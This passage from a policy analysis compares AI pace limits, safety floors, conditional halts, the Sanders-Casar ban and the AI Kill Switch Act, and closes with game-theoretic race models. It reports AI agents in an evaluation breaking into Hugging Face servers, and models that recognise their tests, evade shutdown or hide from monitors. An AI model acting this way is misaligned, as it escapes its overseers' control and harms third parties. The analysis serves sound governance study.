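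The closest thing to a lasting limit on pace is the bill's treatment of systems with dangerous traits. HK01 reports that the ban extends to systems with traits that may precede superintelligence, including the ability to evade shutdown, carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, help design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or improve themselves recursively. In the sponsors' announcement, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. That would severely limit pace if progress comes to depend on automated research. How severely depends on what happens to a system with one of these traits. HK01 describes a prohibition, but according to the announcement the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a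 company could repair the model and keep it. Under a flat prohibition, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face might already have been illegal.

A company that broke the law could face what the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that the government would cancel the company's charter and force it to dissolve. The company could also lose the intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they broke the law recklessly. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

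Fines would probably not deter the largest companies, which could treat a fine as a business expense more easily than a prison term. An earlier Senate bill on advanced AI, S. 2938 of 2025, set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for developers that deployed a covered system without taking part in federal testing, according to Congress Docket. At that minimum, a year of violations would cost $365 million, which a company with tens of billions in revenue might decide to pay.

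Sanders and Casar also argue that they are holding the companies to their own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause development if the technology advanced beyond their ability to keep it safe. But those promises were conditional, whereas the bill's pause would begin on enactment for every company, whether or not its safeguards had failed.

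### Lost benefits

When Amodei proposed new legislation on November 30, 2026, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. He again cited the benefits that a pace limit would delay, along with the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first and his belief that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Scher therefore agree on what to do if nobody can make the systems safe, but they disagree about whether anyone can.

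Neither design would take away AI that people already use. The treaty would allow existing models to keep running and permit specialised systems in fields such as medicine, and the Act's pause applies to new work. People would lose whatever more capable general systems would have achieved during the halt, including the new medicines Amodei expects.

The case for a halt depends more on how much danger it removes than on the size of the benefits it delays. Suppose that a ten-year halt lowered the chance of human extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 400 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years, so faster AI would have to prevent two-thirds of all deaths in that decade to save as many. If the halt lowered the risk by only one percentage point, preventing about 13 percent of deaths would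 be enough. That is still a lot, but an optimist about AI and medicine might expect it. This rough calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests favour the halt, and benefits other than survival, which count against it.

A permanent ban is harder to defend on these grounds. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and applies to only one country. Sanders and Casar could answer the first objection by adding an exit condition like the one in the October statement. A ban that ended on scientific consensus would give the same protection while the danger lasted, without giving up the benefits of superintelligence for good.

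### Power to enforce a limit

A government that can stop anyone from training a large model has great power over an important industry. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their treaty could serve an authoritarian state, since officials would gather chips into central facilities, watch training runs and track researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight.

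That reply works only if such a system would otherwise arrive fairly soon. If superintelligence is many decades away, the treaty would create the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that was not imminent. Scher and colleagues suggest some protections, including narrow legal powers, transparency, and joint control by several countries. Joint control would restrain each government somewhat, although China, an authoritarian state, would hold one of the council's two founding seats.

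How much power officials gain also depends on the kind of limit. A compute cap leaves them little discretion, because a planned run is either above or below the number, and a court can check. The treaty's research restrictions and the Sanders bill's charter system leave them more. Under the charter system, the department could modify a system it considered dangerous, disable it or disconnect it from the internet. Amodei's worry about political favouritism in safety testing applies more strongly to charters, because a hostile administration could use a charter decision to close a company down.

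### Defining superintelligence

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague about what it forbids, and superintelligence is hard to define precisely enough. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, their summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that performs about as well as people across cognitive tasks. If it did, a product already on sale might have met the bill's definition.

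The version announced on September 23 is narrower, covering only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This probably excludes today's models, but the text would have to specify whether "human" means an average person or the best expert, and what counts as a separate domain. The second part of the definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, and a capable model might hide the ability. Requiring recklessness for a prison sentence protects people who break the law by honest mistake, but a jury would still need to know which systems the law covers.

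These are largely the same measurement problems that weaken safety floors, and a ban defined by capability has them too. Legislators can avoid them by defining the covered systems with a number, as the Act's pause does. The 2025 Senate bill did the same, according to its text on the U.S. Congress website, setting the line at 10²⁶ operations and letting the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition by rule. The treaty's cap on training requires no legal test for superintelligence. An inspector enforcing it would need to know how many operations a company had used, but would not have to decide whether the resulting system was smarter than a person.

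## The case for conditional halts and combined rules

An inspector can apply a compute cap without judging whether a model is dangerous, but for the same reason the cap also stops harmless training runs. Supporters of conditional halts would let development continue until evidence of danger appears, with a law already in place to stop or slow it then. If no such evidence appears, society has lost little beyond what it spent looking.

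They can also argue that a slowdown is more useful later than earlier. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Scher and colleagues would answer that a government that waits for a sign of danger may wait too long. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such a sign will come early enough to act on.

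A conditional halt needs a trigger, someone to decide whether it has been met, and a condition for resuming. Suppose a law stops work on any model that copies itself to an outside server. Even with a trigger that seems this clear, somebody has to establish that the copying happened, and the developer has the records. The condition for resuming is harder to set, because a model that passes when retested may have lost the tendency to copy itself or may only have learned to recognise the test.

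A conditional halt can also shift the burden of proof. The government has to show that a model is dangerous until the halt is triggered, after which the developer may have to show that it is safe, as an aircraft maker must from the start. A legislature unwilling to put that burden on every new model might accept it for models that have already given cause for alarm.

### Coordinated pausing and a conditional treaty

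Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out an early version in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put adequate precautions in place.
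5. The developers resume only once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The third step, the shared pause, separates this scheme from an ordinary safety test. If only the company that found the danger had to stop, it would lose ground to its rivals and would have a reason not to look hard for dangers. A shared pause removes much of that disadvantage. It is also a sensible precaution, since rivals using similar methods may be close to the same capability. But it makes a careful company stop because of another company's model, and companies would argue about which work counts as related.

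Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, all use a single auditor whose findings would bind them, or be required by law to run the tests and to pause. The legal version suits a competitive industry best, because a developer cannot leave when staying becomes expensive, and it avoids much of the antitrust risk of competitors agreeing to slow down.

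Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed an international version in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Their conditional AI safety treaty would require rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

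The conditional treaty and the one that Scher and colleagues drafted both use a compute threshold, but under the conditional treaty a company that crosses the threshold comes under supervision and may continue if the audits go well. That decision depends on what the institutes consider unacceptable, so they would need a standard for judging this and enough independence to apply it to a company from their own country.

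### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for less than either design. They wanted only the means to slow down later, because competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a tally from shortly after the letter's publication, with 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Based on rough employee counts from LinkedIn, that was about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Senior staff signed at higher rates, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

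The letter does not specify what would trigger a pause, who would decide on it or when work could resume, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. One OpenAI signatory described a deadly race that no company would leave on its own, while another supported pacing but promised to fight any attempt at a permanent pause. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence that they support any particular law.

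Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter played down the danger. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was 2 percent or 90 percent. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either the current trouble with models escaping tests or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it was the right choice, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

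Before the Hugging Face break-in, Mowshowitz supported a conditional halt. He thought it premature to slow the whole industry, but wanted any laboratory that failed its safety requirements to stop training frontier models until it met them.

### Amodei's September plan

Amodei gave two reasons for going further in September. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

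The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company hosts embedded evaluators who can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where antitrust law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

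Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and protect their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. It does not mean halting training or technical progress. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted companies to start setting standards together without waiting for a law, since laws take time. Altman agreed with the general aim.

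The September plan did not specify how much slower companies should go or what evidence should make them stop. Amodei addressed both questions, at least in outline, two months later.

### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that legislation combine risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a broader rule for pacing the frontier. The first three are mostly safety floors and disclosure rules, and the last two are pace limits.

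Under the proposal summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security when they begin training a new frontier model, start using it internally or release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, filling the main gap in Anthropic's earlier framework. Embedded evaluators, voluntary in September, would become compulsory for every frontier company, on the model of supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

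The fourth principle, the speed limit, is the most novel. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes it in full. Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. One end is the routine work companies have given models for years, such as writing code to filter data. The other end is what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may become possible soon and that no company should do it.

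The law would keep companies away from that extreme by imposing a waiting period. A company with a significantly more capable frontier model could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Diario TI reports that safety work would be exempt, so the company's alignment researchers could use the new model immediately while its capability researchers continued to use the old one.

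The waiting period limits how quickly one generation can follow another. If every generation needs help from the one before, a 60-day wait allows about six generations a year even if training takes no time, and a 90-day wait allows about four. In practice training takes weeks or months, so there would be fewer. The AI Futures Project's nine-month version of the rule would allow little more than one a year.

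But the wait does not limit how much more capable each generation is, and the older model keeps working on capabilities during it. A company might also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly greater" than the last. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, not its immediate predecessor.

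The wait also ends after ninety days unless the agency extends it, so a company could start using a model that evaluators still found confusing. The fifth principle adds a safety condition. The law would slow AI by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security," as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei prefers this to a compute cap. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he proposes no values for them.

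The principles could work better together. Embedded evaluators could notice that a model had crossed a threshold before the company announced it. The waiting period would give them time to test the model before it helped to build the next one, and the power to block would give their findings some effect. A company that did excellent safety work could still advance, but no faster than the waiting period allowed.

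### Is the speed limit slow enough?

Anthropic adopted a trial 14-day wait before using a new frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers this almost worthless. He supposes that after six more generations of its models, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than three months. Häggström notes that even this is generous to Amodei, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait and that as many as six generations remain.

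On the same assumptions, the wait that Amodei proposes for the law would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September. With only three generations left, it would add six to nine months. The legal version is therefore a serious proposal, unlike the trial, but it would reach his target only if the agency used its power to extend the wait or the fifth principle stopped some models for longer.

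Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, also thinks the waiting periods are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. That is a fair description of the parts of the proposal that specify numbers, but it may go too far as a description of the whole, since an agency with strict thresholds could prevent much of that acceleration.

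### Why not a pause?

As Mowshowitz replied on December 2, Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build AI first is an argument only against a pause that leaves China out. Mowshowitz asked Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If Amodei would still oppose it, China is not the decisive issue, and his case depends on the benefits of AI and on his confidence about safety.

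Amodei argues that careful choices by developers can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz found no explanation for that confidence. The claim is plausible for current models because safeguards solve most of their problems in practice, as Mowshowitz accepts. It does not follow that the same would be true of systems far more capable than people.

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it lost this confidence is also a conditional halt, but a poor one. It takes effect only if people with a large financial interest in staying confident lose their confidence, and the same people decide whether that has happened. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei gives no reason to expect that he would notice in time. But Amodei does not ask anyone to rely on the promise, since he proposes a law with outside evaluators and a regulator who could block a model.

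Mowshowitz supports most of that law, including its provisions that states may regulate more strictly and that compliance will not protect companies from lawsuits. But he doubts whether the first three principles would have much effect, because companies such as xAI and Meta could write risk reports that satisfied the rules and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy. He also thinks companies have given embedded evaluators less access than employees have, to protect their intellectual property. When the evaluation group METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI.

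Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will support a bill that puts it into effect. In a post that Common Dreams reproduced, he told readers to judge the company by its actions. He wrote that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have displaced some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. This makes the five principles less likely to be enacted, though it doesn't count against the principles themselves. Within hours of the essay, OpenAI published a rival plan that relies on standards agreed among companies and gives government no specific role.

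### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress already has a bill for halting AI systems after something goes wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast reported that in late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and Lieu still hoped to pass it before the session ended.

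The sponsors could also point to an improvised halt the month before. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities worried officials. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Americans therefore lost access to both models for more than two weeks because of a rule meant for foreigners. A law written specifically for halting models could be more precise.

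The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover any AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A fixed dollar threshold exempts larger and larger training runs as computing gets cheaper, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year.

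The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. This requirement is a safety floor because it applies before anything has gone wrong. It works only for copies the company controls, so if a developer has published a model's weights or a thief has taken them, nobody can shut down all the copies.

The conditional halt takes effect when the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by the AI that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Some behaviour can also qualify without causing damage, such as interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. The Secretary could then order action in proportion to the incident, from restricting a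 few accounts to a full shutdown. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the company would carry out the order itself, since the government would have no direct access to its servers.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

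The Secretary could fine companies up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A year of defiance could cost $7.3 billion, enough to matter even to the largest AI companies, although the Secretary could choose a much smaller fine.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill contains no condition for lifting an order. A company under a kill-switch order would have no list of repairs to work from, and the public would have no assurance that the fault had been fixed when the model came back. The actions the bill names concern running models and giving people access to them, and it doesn't mention stopping a training run.

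### The test that got out

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, but Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency power. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." (*Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.) OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation.

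A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents on Hugging Face's live servers had left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the evaluation was still running when the agents broke in. OpenAI could also say that it had prompted the models to exploit weaknesses in software, so they were pursuing an intended goal, though somewhere OpenAI had not intended. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, gave Reason a similar description of the event for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

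The second possible gap concerns unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude one of the models in the break-in because it was still internal. The text is less clear. The bill defines a covered system by development cost alone, so a company that qualifies through one product might have the same duties for all its expensive models, including unreleased ones. A company that sold nothing and used its best model only for its own research would clearly be exempt, even if the model were dangerous.

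It makes sense to treat tests differently, because developers would run gentler tests if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. A narrower exemption could still avoid that problem by protecting only what stays inside the test environment. The law would then cover anything that reaches somebody else's computers. Congress would have to make the change itself, because the Secretary's power to update definitions does not extend to "covered incident".

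Thierer also predicts that officials would misuse the power and that companies would do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, instead expects companies that can shut down their systems to win customers from those that cannot. Neither offers much evidence, but if Beall is right about what customers want, companies would have a commercial reason to exceed the minimum.

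### Triggers under strain

A halt triggered only after harm occurs can come too late. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary must then determine that one has occurred. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the models could improve as much in those 15 days as they used to in a month. Amodei fears that a model could spread across the internet, which might take much less time.

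Capability thresholds could take effect before anyone is hurt, but only if tests find the capability. That is doubtful, because Astra can recognise about half of its tests. One DeepMind employee who signed the July letter said that researchers can test whether a model behaves well but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project conclude that regulators cannot safely judge models one at a time. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval.

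An easily measured trigger may measure the wrong thing. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure of capability. But two models with equal perplexity can differ greatly in their skill at hacking, depending on their later training. Some clauses of the Kill Switch Act have the reverse problem, in that they target relevant behaviour but define it too broadly. Read literally, the clause on concealment covers a model that hides one trivial action from a monitor. Officials would have to ignore most such incidents, and might then overlook one that mattered.

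A trigger can also weaken when it is most needed, as with the exception for rivals' releases in OpenAI's framework, which Rodriguez describes. A statute could remove that exception, but officials would then face the pressure to relax the trigger. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on would cause immediate, visible harm in order to prevent an uncertain one, so a shutdown becomes harder to order the more widely a company sells its model. The bill also tells the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

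Automatic triggers would leave officials less room to give way, as would a rule that keeps a halt in place until the developer meets the conditions for lifting it. The FRONTIER Act's orders lapse unless the Secretary renews them, so the work can resume if the Secretary does nothing.

A legislature could go further and let an inconclusive safety test trigger a halt. That rule would have stopped Astra's release, because its evaluation was inconclusive. It would also stop every later model that could detect when it was being tested, until researchers found a test the model could not recognise. If that took years, the conditional halt would delay AI for as long as a pause would, and might restrict it more strictly than a compute cap.

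## Which failure each rule corrects in a model of the race

Economists and game theorists have modeled the AI race, and their assumptions largely determine which rule does better. A safety floor works very well in a model where all the precautions already exist but competition keeps developers from using them. It does much less when researchers still have to discover the precautions.

### A race without a clock

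*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, still cited in later work, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the losing teams chose.

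The larger the maximum μ, the more skill matters and the less a team improves its chances by skimping on safety. If μ is small, a careless team can beat a much more capable one. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n when there are n teams. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no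 team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With μ = 1 and two teams at the maximum enmity the model allows (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose total safety and there is no disaster.

Now suppose a law requires s = 1. Every team's score falls by the same amount, so each is as likely to win as before, but the chance of disaster falls to zero. The teams also benefit. In the two-team example, the law raises each team's chance of building a successful AI from 25 percent to 50 percent. A weaker floor also helps, since a legal minimum of 0.9 would leave a 10 percent chance of disaster.

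This result assumes that total safety is possible and that a team can get it immediately, with a lower score as the only penalty. The score determines who wins but not when, so if all the teams take every precaution, the AI arrives no later than if none of them do. A pace limit would achieve nothing in this model, because extra time doesn't make the winner any safer.

If a country cannot race while taking full precautions, the strictest safety floor is equivalent to a pace limit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival countries under this assumption, so full safety (s = 1) means a moratorium. A country that races has a lower safety level, 0.85 in the paper's main case, which gives it a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A law requiring s = 1 would therefore impose a pause.

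Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when both teams' capabilities are public, because a team with a narrow lead cuts safety to protect that lead. This is an argument against requiring companies to disclose how capable their models are, but not against requiring them to disclose their precautions.

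But these teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and reaches the opposite conclusion. If a firm can hide its new capabilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. AI companies watch and respond to each other, so this model is probably the better guide to disclosure.

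### When safe work is slower

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the time a developer loses to safety testing an "alignment tax". *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) builds its model around this delay. Companies must complete a number of development steps to win a large prize, and they earn smaller amounts along the way. A safe company pays for precautions at every step. An unsafe company pays nothing and moves v times as fast, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of that setback is p if the company skips precautions at every step.

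The companies in the model tend to copy whoever is earning more, so successful behaviour spreads without any company calculating the best strategy. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, came from biology.

When the prize is near and much larger than the earnings along the way, the outcome depends almost entirely on v and p. If both companies are unsafe, they reach the prize v times as fast, and each keeps its share with probability 1 − p. Both would do better to be safe if v(1 − p) is less than 1, that is, if p is greater than 1 − 1/v.

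Companies may still be unsafe, because an unsafe company racing a safe rival finishes sooner and takes the whole prize instead of half. Safe behaviour therefore tends to spread only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, these two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk of a setback is above 78 percent, companies choose to be safe out of self-interest and don't need a rule. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all earn more if they were all safe, but competition makes them unsafe, so a safety floor helps. Below 33 percent, the companies as a group gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks, so a floor would leave them worse off.

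The middle range grows with the number of competitors. With five companies, its upper end rises to 94 percent, because one unsafe company is enough to beat all the safe ones.

The model supports different policies for a long race. If the prize is far away, companies care more about what they earn at each step, and most behave safely unless the risk is low. Han and colleagues found conditions in which companies would be too cautious and earn more on average if regulators monitored them less. AI companies that expect to automate AI research soon probably see themselves in a short race.

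A floor in this model also delays the prize, which takes 50% longer to reach when v is 1.5. The delay itself doesn't reduce the risk, which depends only on how often a company skips precautions. But a pace limit could still reduce the risk by giving companies less reason to skip them. Han and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of development appears essential in a short race. In their model, the main reward for skipping precautions is finishing first. If a law held every company to the same speed, an unsafe company could no longer beat a safe one to the prize. It would save a little on precautions and risk losing half of a very large prize, so it would usually do better to be safe.

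Pace limits may therefore discourage corner-cutting as well as give researchers more time. The limits would have to be tight, however, because in this model a company that finishes even slightly ahead wins the whole prize.

### When sanctions lower welfare

A regulator may not know which of the three ranges an industry is in. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a sanction on every unsafe company, whatever the level of risk. The sanction slows the offender. In one case, an unsafe company drops from 1.5 times a safe company's speed to half that company's speed.

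Sanctioning unsafe companies leads more companies to develop safely at both medium and low risk. At medium risk it also raises companies' average earnings, but at low risk it reduces them, because the group would have done better with fast, unsafe development. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A milder sanction that only cancels the unsafe company's speed advantage causes less over-regulation, but it also does less good at medium risk.

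To apply sanctions only where the risk is high enough, a regulator would need to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance, and there is little data on either for a new technology. Han and colleagues propose voluntary commitments instead. Companies may promise each other to be safe, and only those that break the promise face a sanction. In the version where companies punish each other, a company that makes the promise keeps it with others that have made it, but races against any that refuse. In the simulations, voluntary commitments preserved fast development where the risk was low and made companies safer in the middle range.

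This finding is weak evidence against safety floors for catastrophic risks, because "welfare" in these papers means the average payoff of the competing companies. In the basic model, a disaster harms only the company that causes it. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which rivals share the loss, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race, which is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can be low enough to justify skipping precautions. A company that stands to lose only its own winnings may reasonably take that gamble, but taking it would be appalling if the disaster killed millions of people.

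Including those people would make unsafe development much less attractive to society and shrink the range in which a floor does harm, perhaps to almost nothing when the risk is extinction. The result is more useful for ordinary product failures, where the company bears most of the loss.

The models are also too coarse to help much in deciding how strict a floor should be. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, notes that they focus on the extremes of safe and unsafe development. A real statute would usually require some precautions and leave out others.

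### Races in which safety takes time

Both of these models concern corner-cutting, while Fudenberg and Koh model the lack of adequate precautions. Their two firms cannot invest in safety. The level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a constant rate whatever the firms do. Once the more capable firm passes that level, a disaster becomes possible, and the danger does not fall as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

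In this model, a safety floor could only require firms to stay below the safe level, which would be a pace limit. The firms may hold back without one, since they have a lot to lose. They race when the danger is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium once the danger is high enough. In between, they might do either, depending on what each expects of the other. A law could be particularly useful in that middle range, where firms would be willing to slow down if they trusted each other to do the same. It could also be useful at lower levels of danger, because the firms consider only their own lost profits.

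*Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws on a similar model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as developers can handle a higher level of capability than they have reached.

### A worked example

The example below expresses both failures in one formula. Its numbers are invented to show how the two rules compare and are not estimates of real risk.

Suppose AI advances in steps, each a clearly more capable generation of models. A step can go wrong because the developer skipped a known precaution. Let s now be the share of known precautions that developers take, and let k be the risk at each step if they take none. The risk from skipped precautions at each step is then k(1 − s).

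A step can also go wrong because of a hazard that no known precaution covers. Let u be that risk if one step follows another immediately, and T the number of months between steps. Researchers use the time to learn about the new hazards, which reduces the risk to u·e^(−T/12). After a wait of 12 months, about 37 percent of it remains. Combining the two, the risk per step is:

1 − (1 − k(1 − s)) × (1 − u·e^(−T/12))

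Let k be 20 percent and u be 10 percent. Without a new law, developers take 80 percent of known precautions and complete a step every four months. Each step then carries a risk of 4 percent from skipped precautions and about 7 percent from unfamiliar hazards. The floor raises s to 1, and the pace limit raises T to 12. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster over five steps, with a smaller and a larger value of u for comparison.

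| Rule | s | T (months) | Risk if u = 1% | Risk if u = 10% | Risk if u = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0.8 | 4 | 21.3% | 43.8% | 62.4% |
| Safety floor only | 1 | 4 | 3.5% | 31.0% | 53.9% |
| Pace limit only | 0.8 | 12 | 20.0% | 32.4% | 44.4% |
| Both | 1 | 12 | 1.8% | 17.1% | 31.8% |

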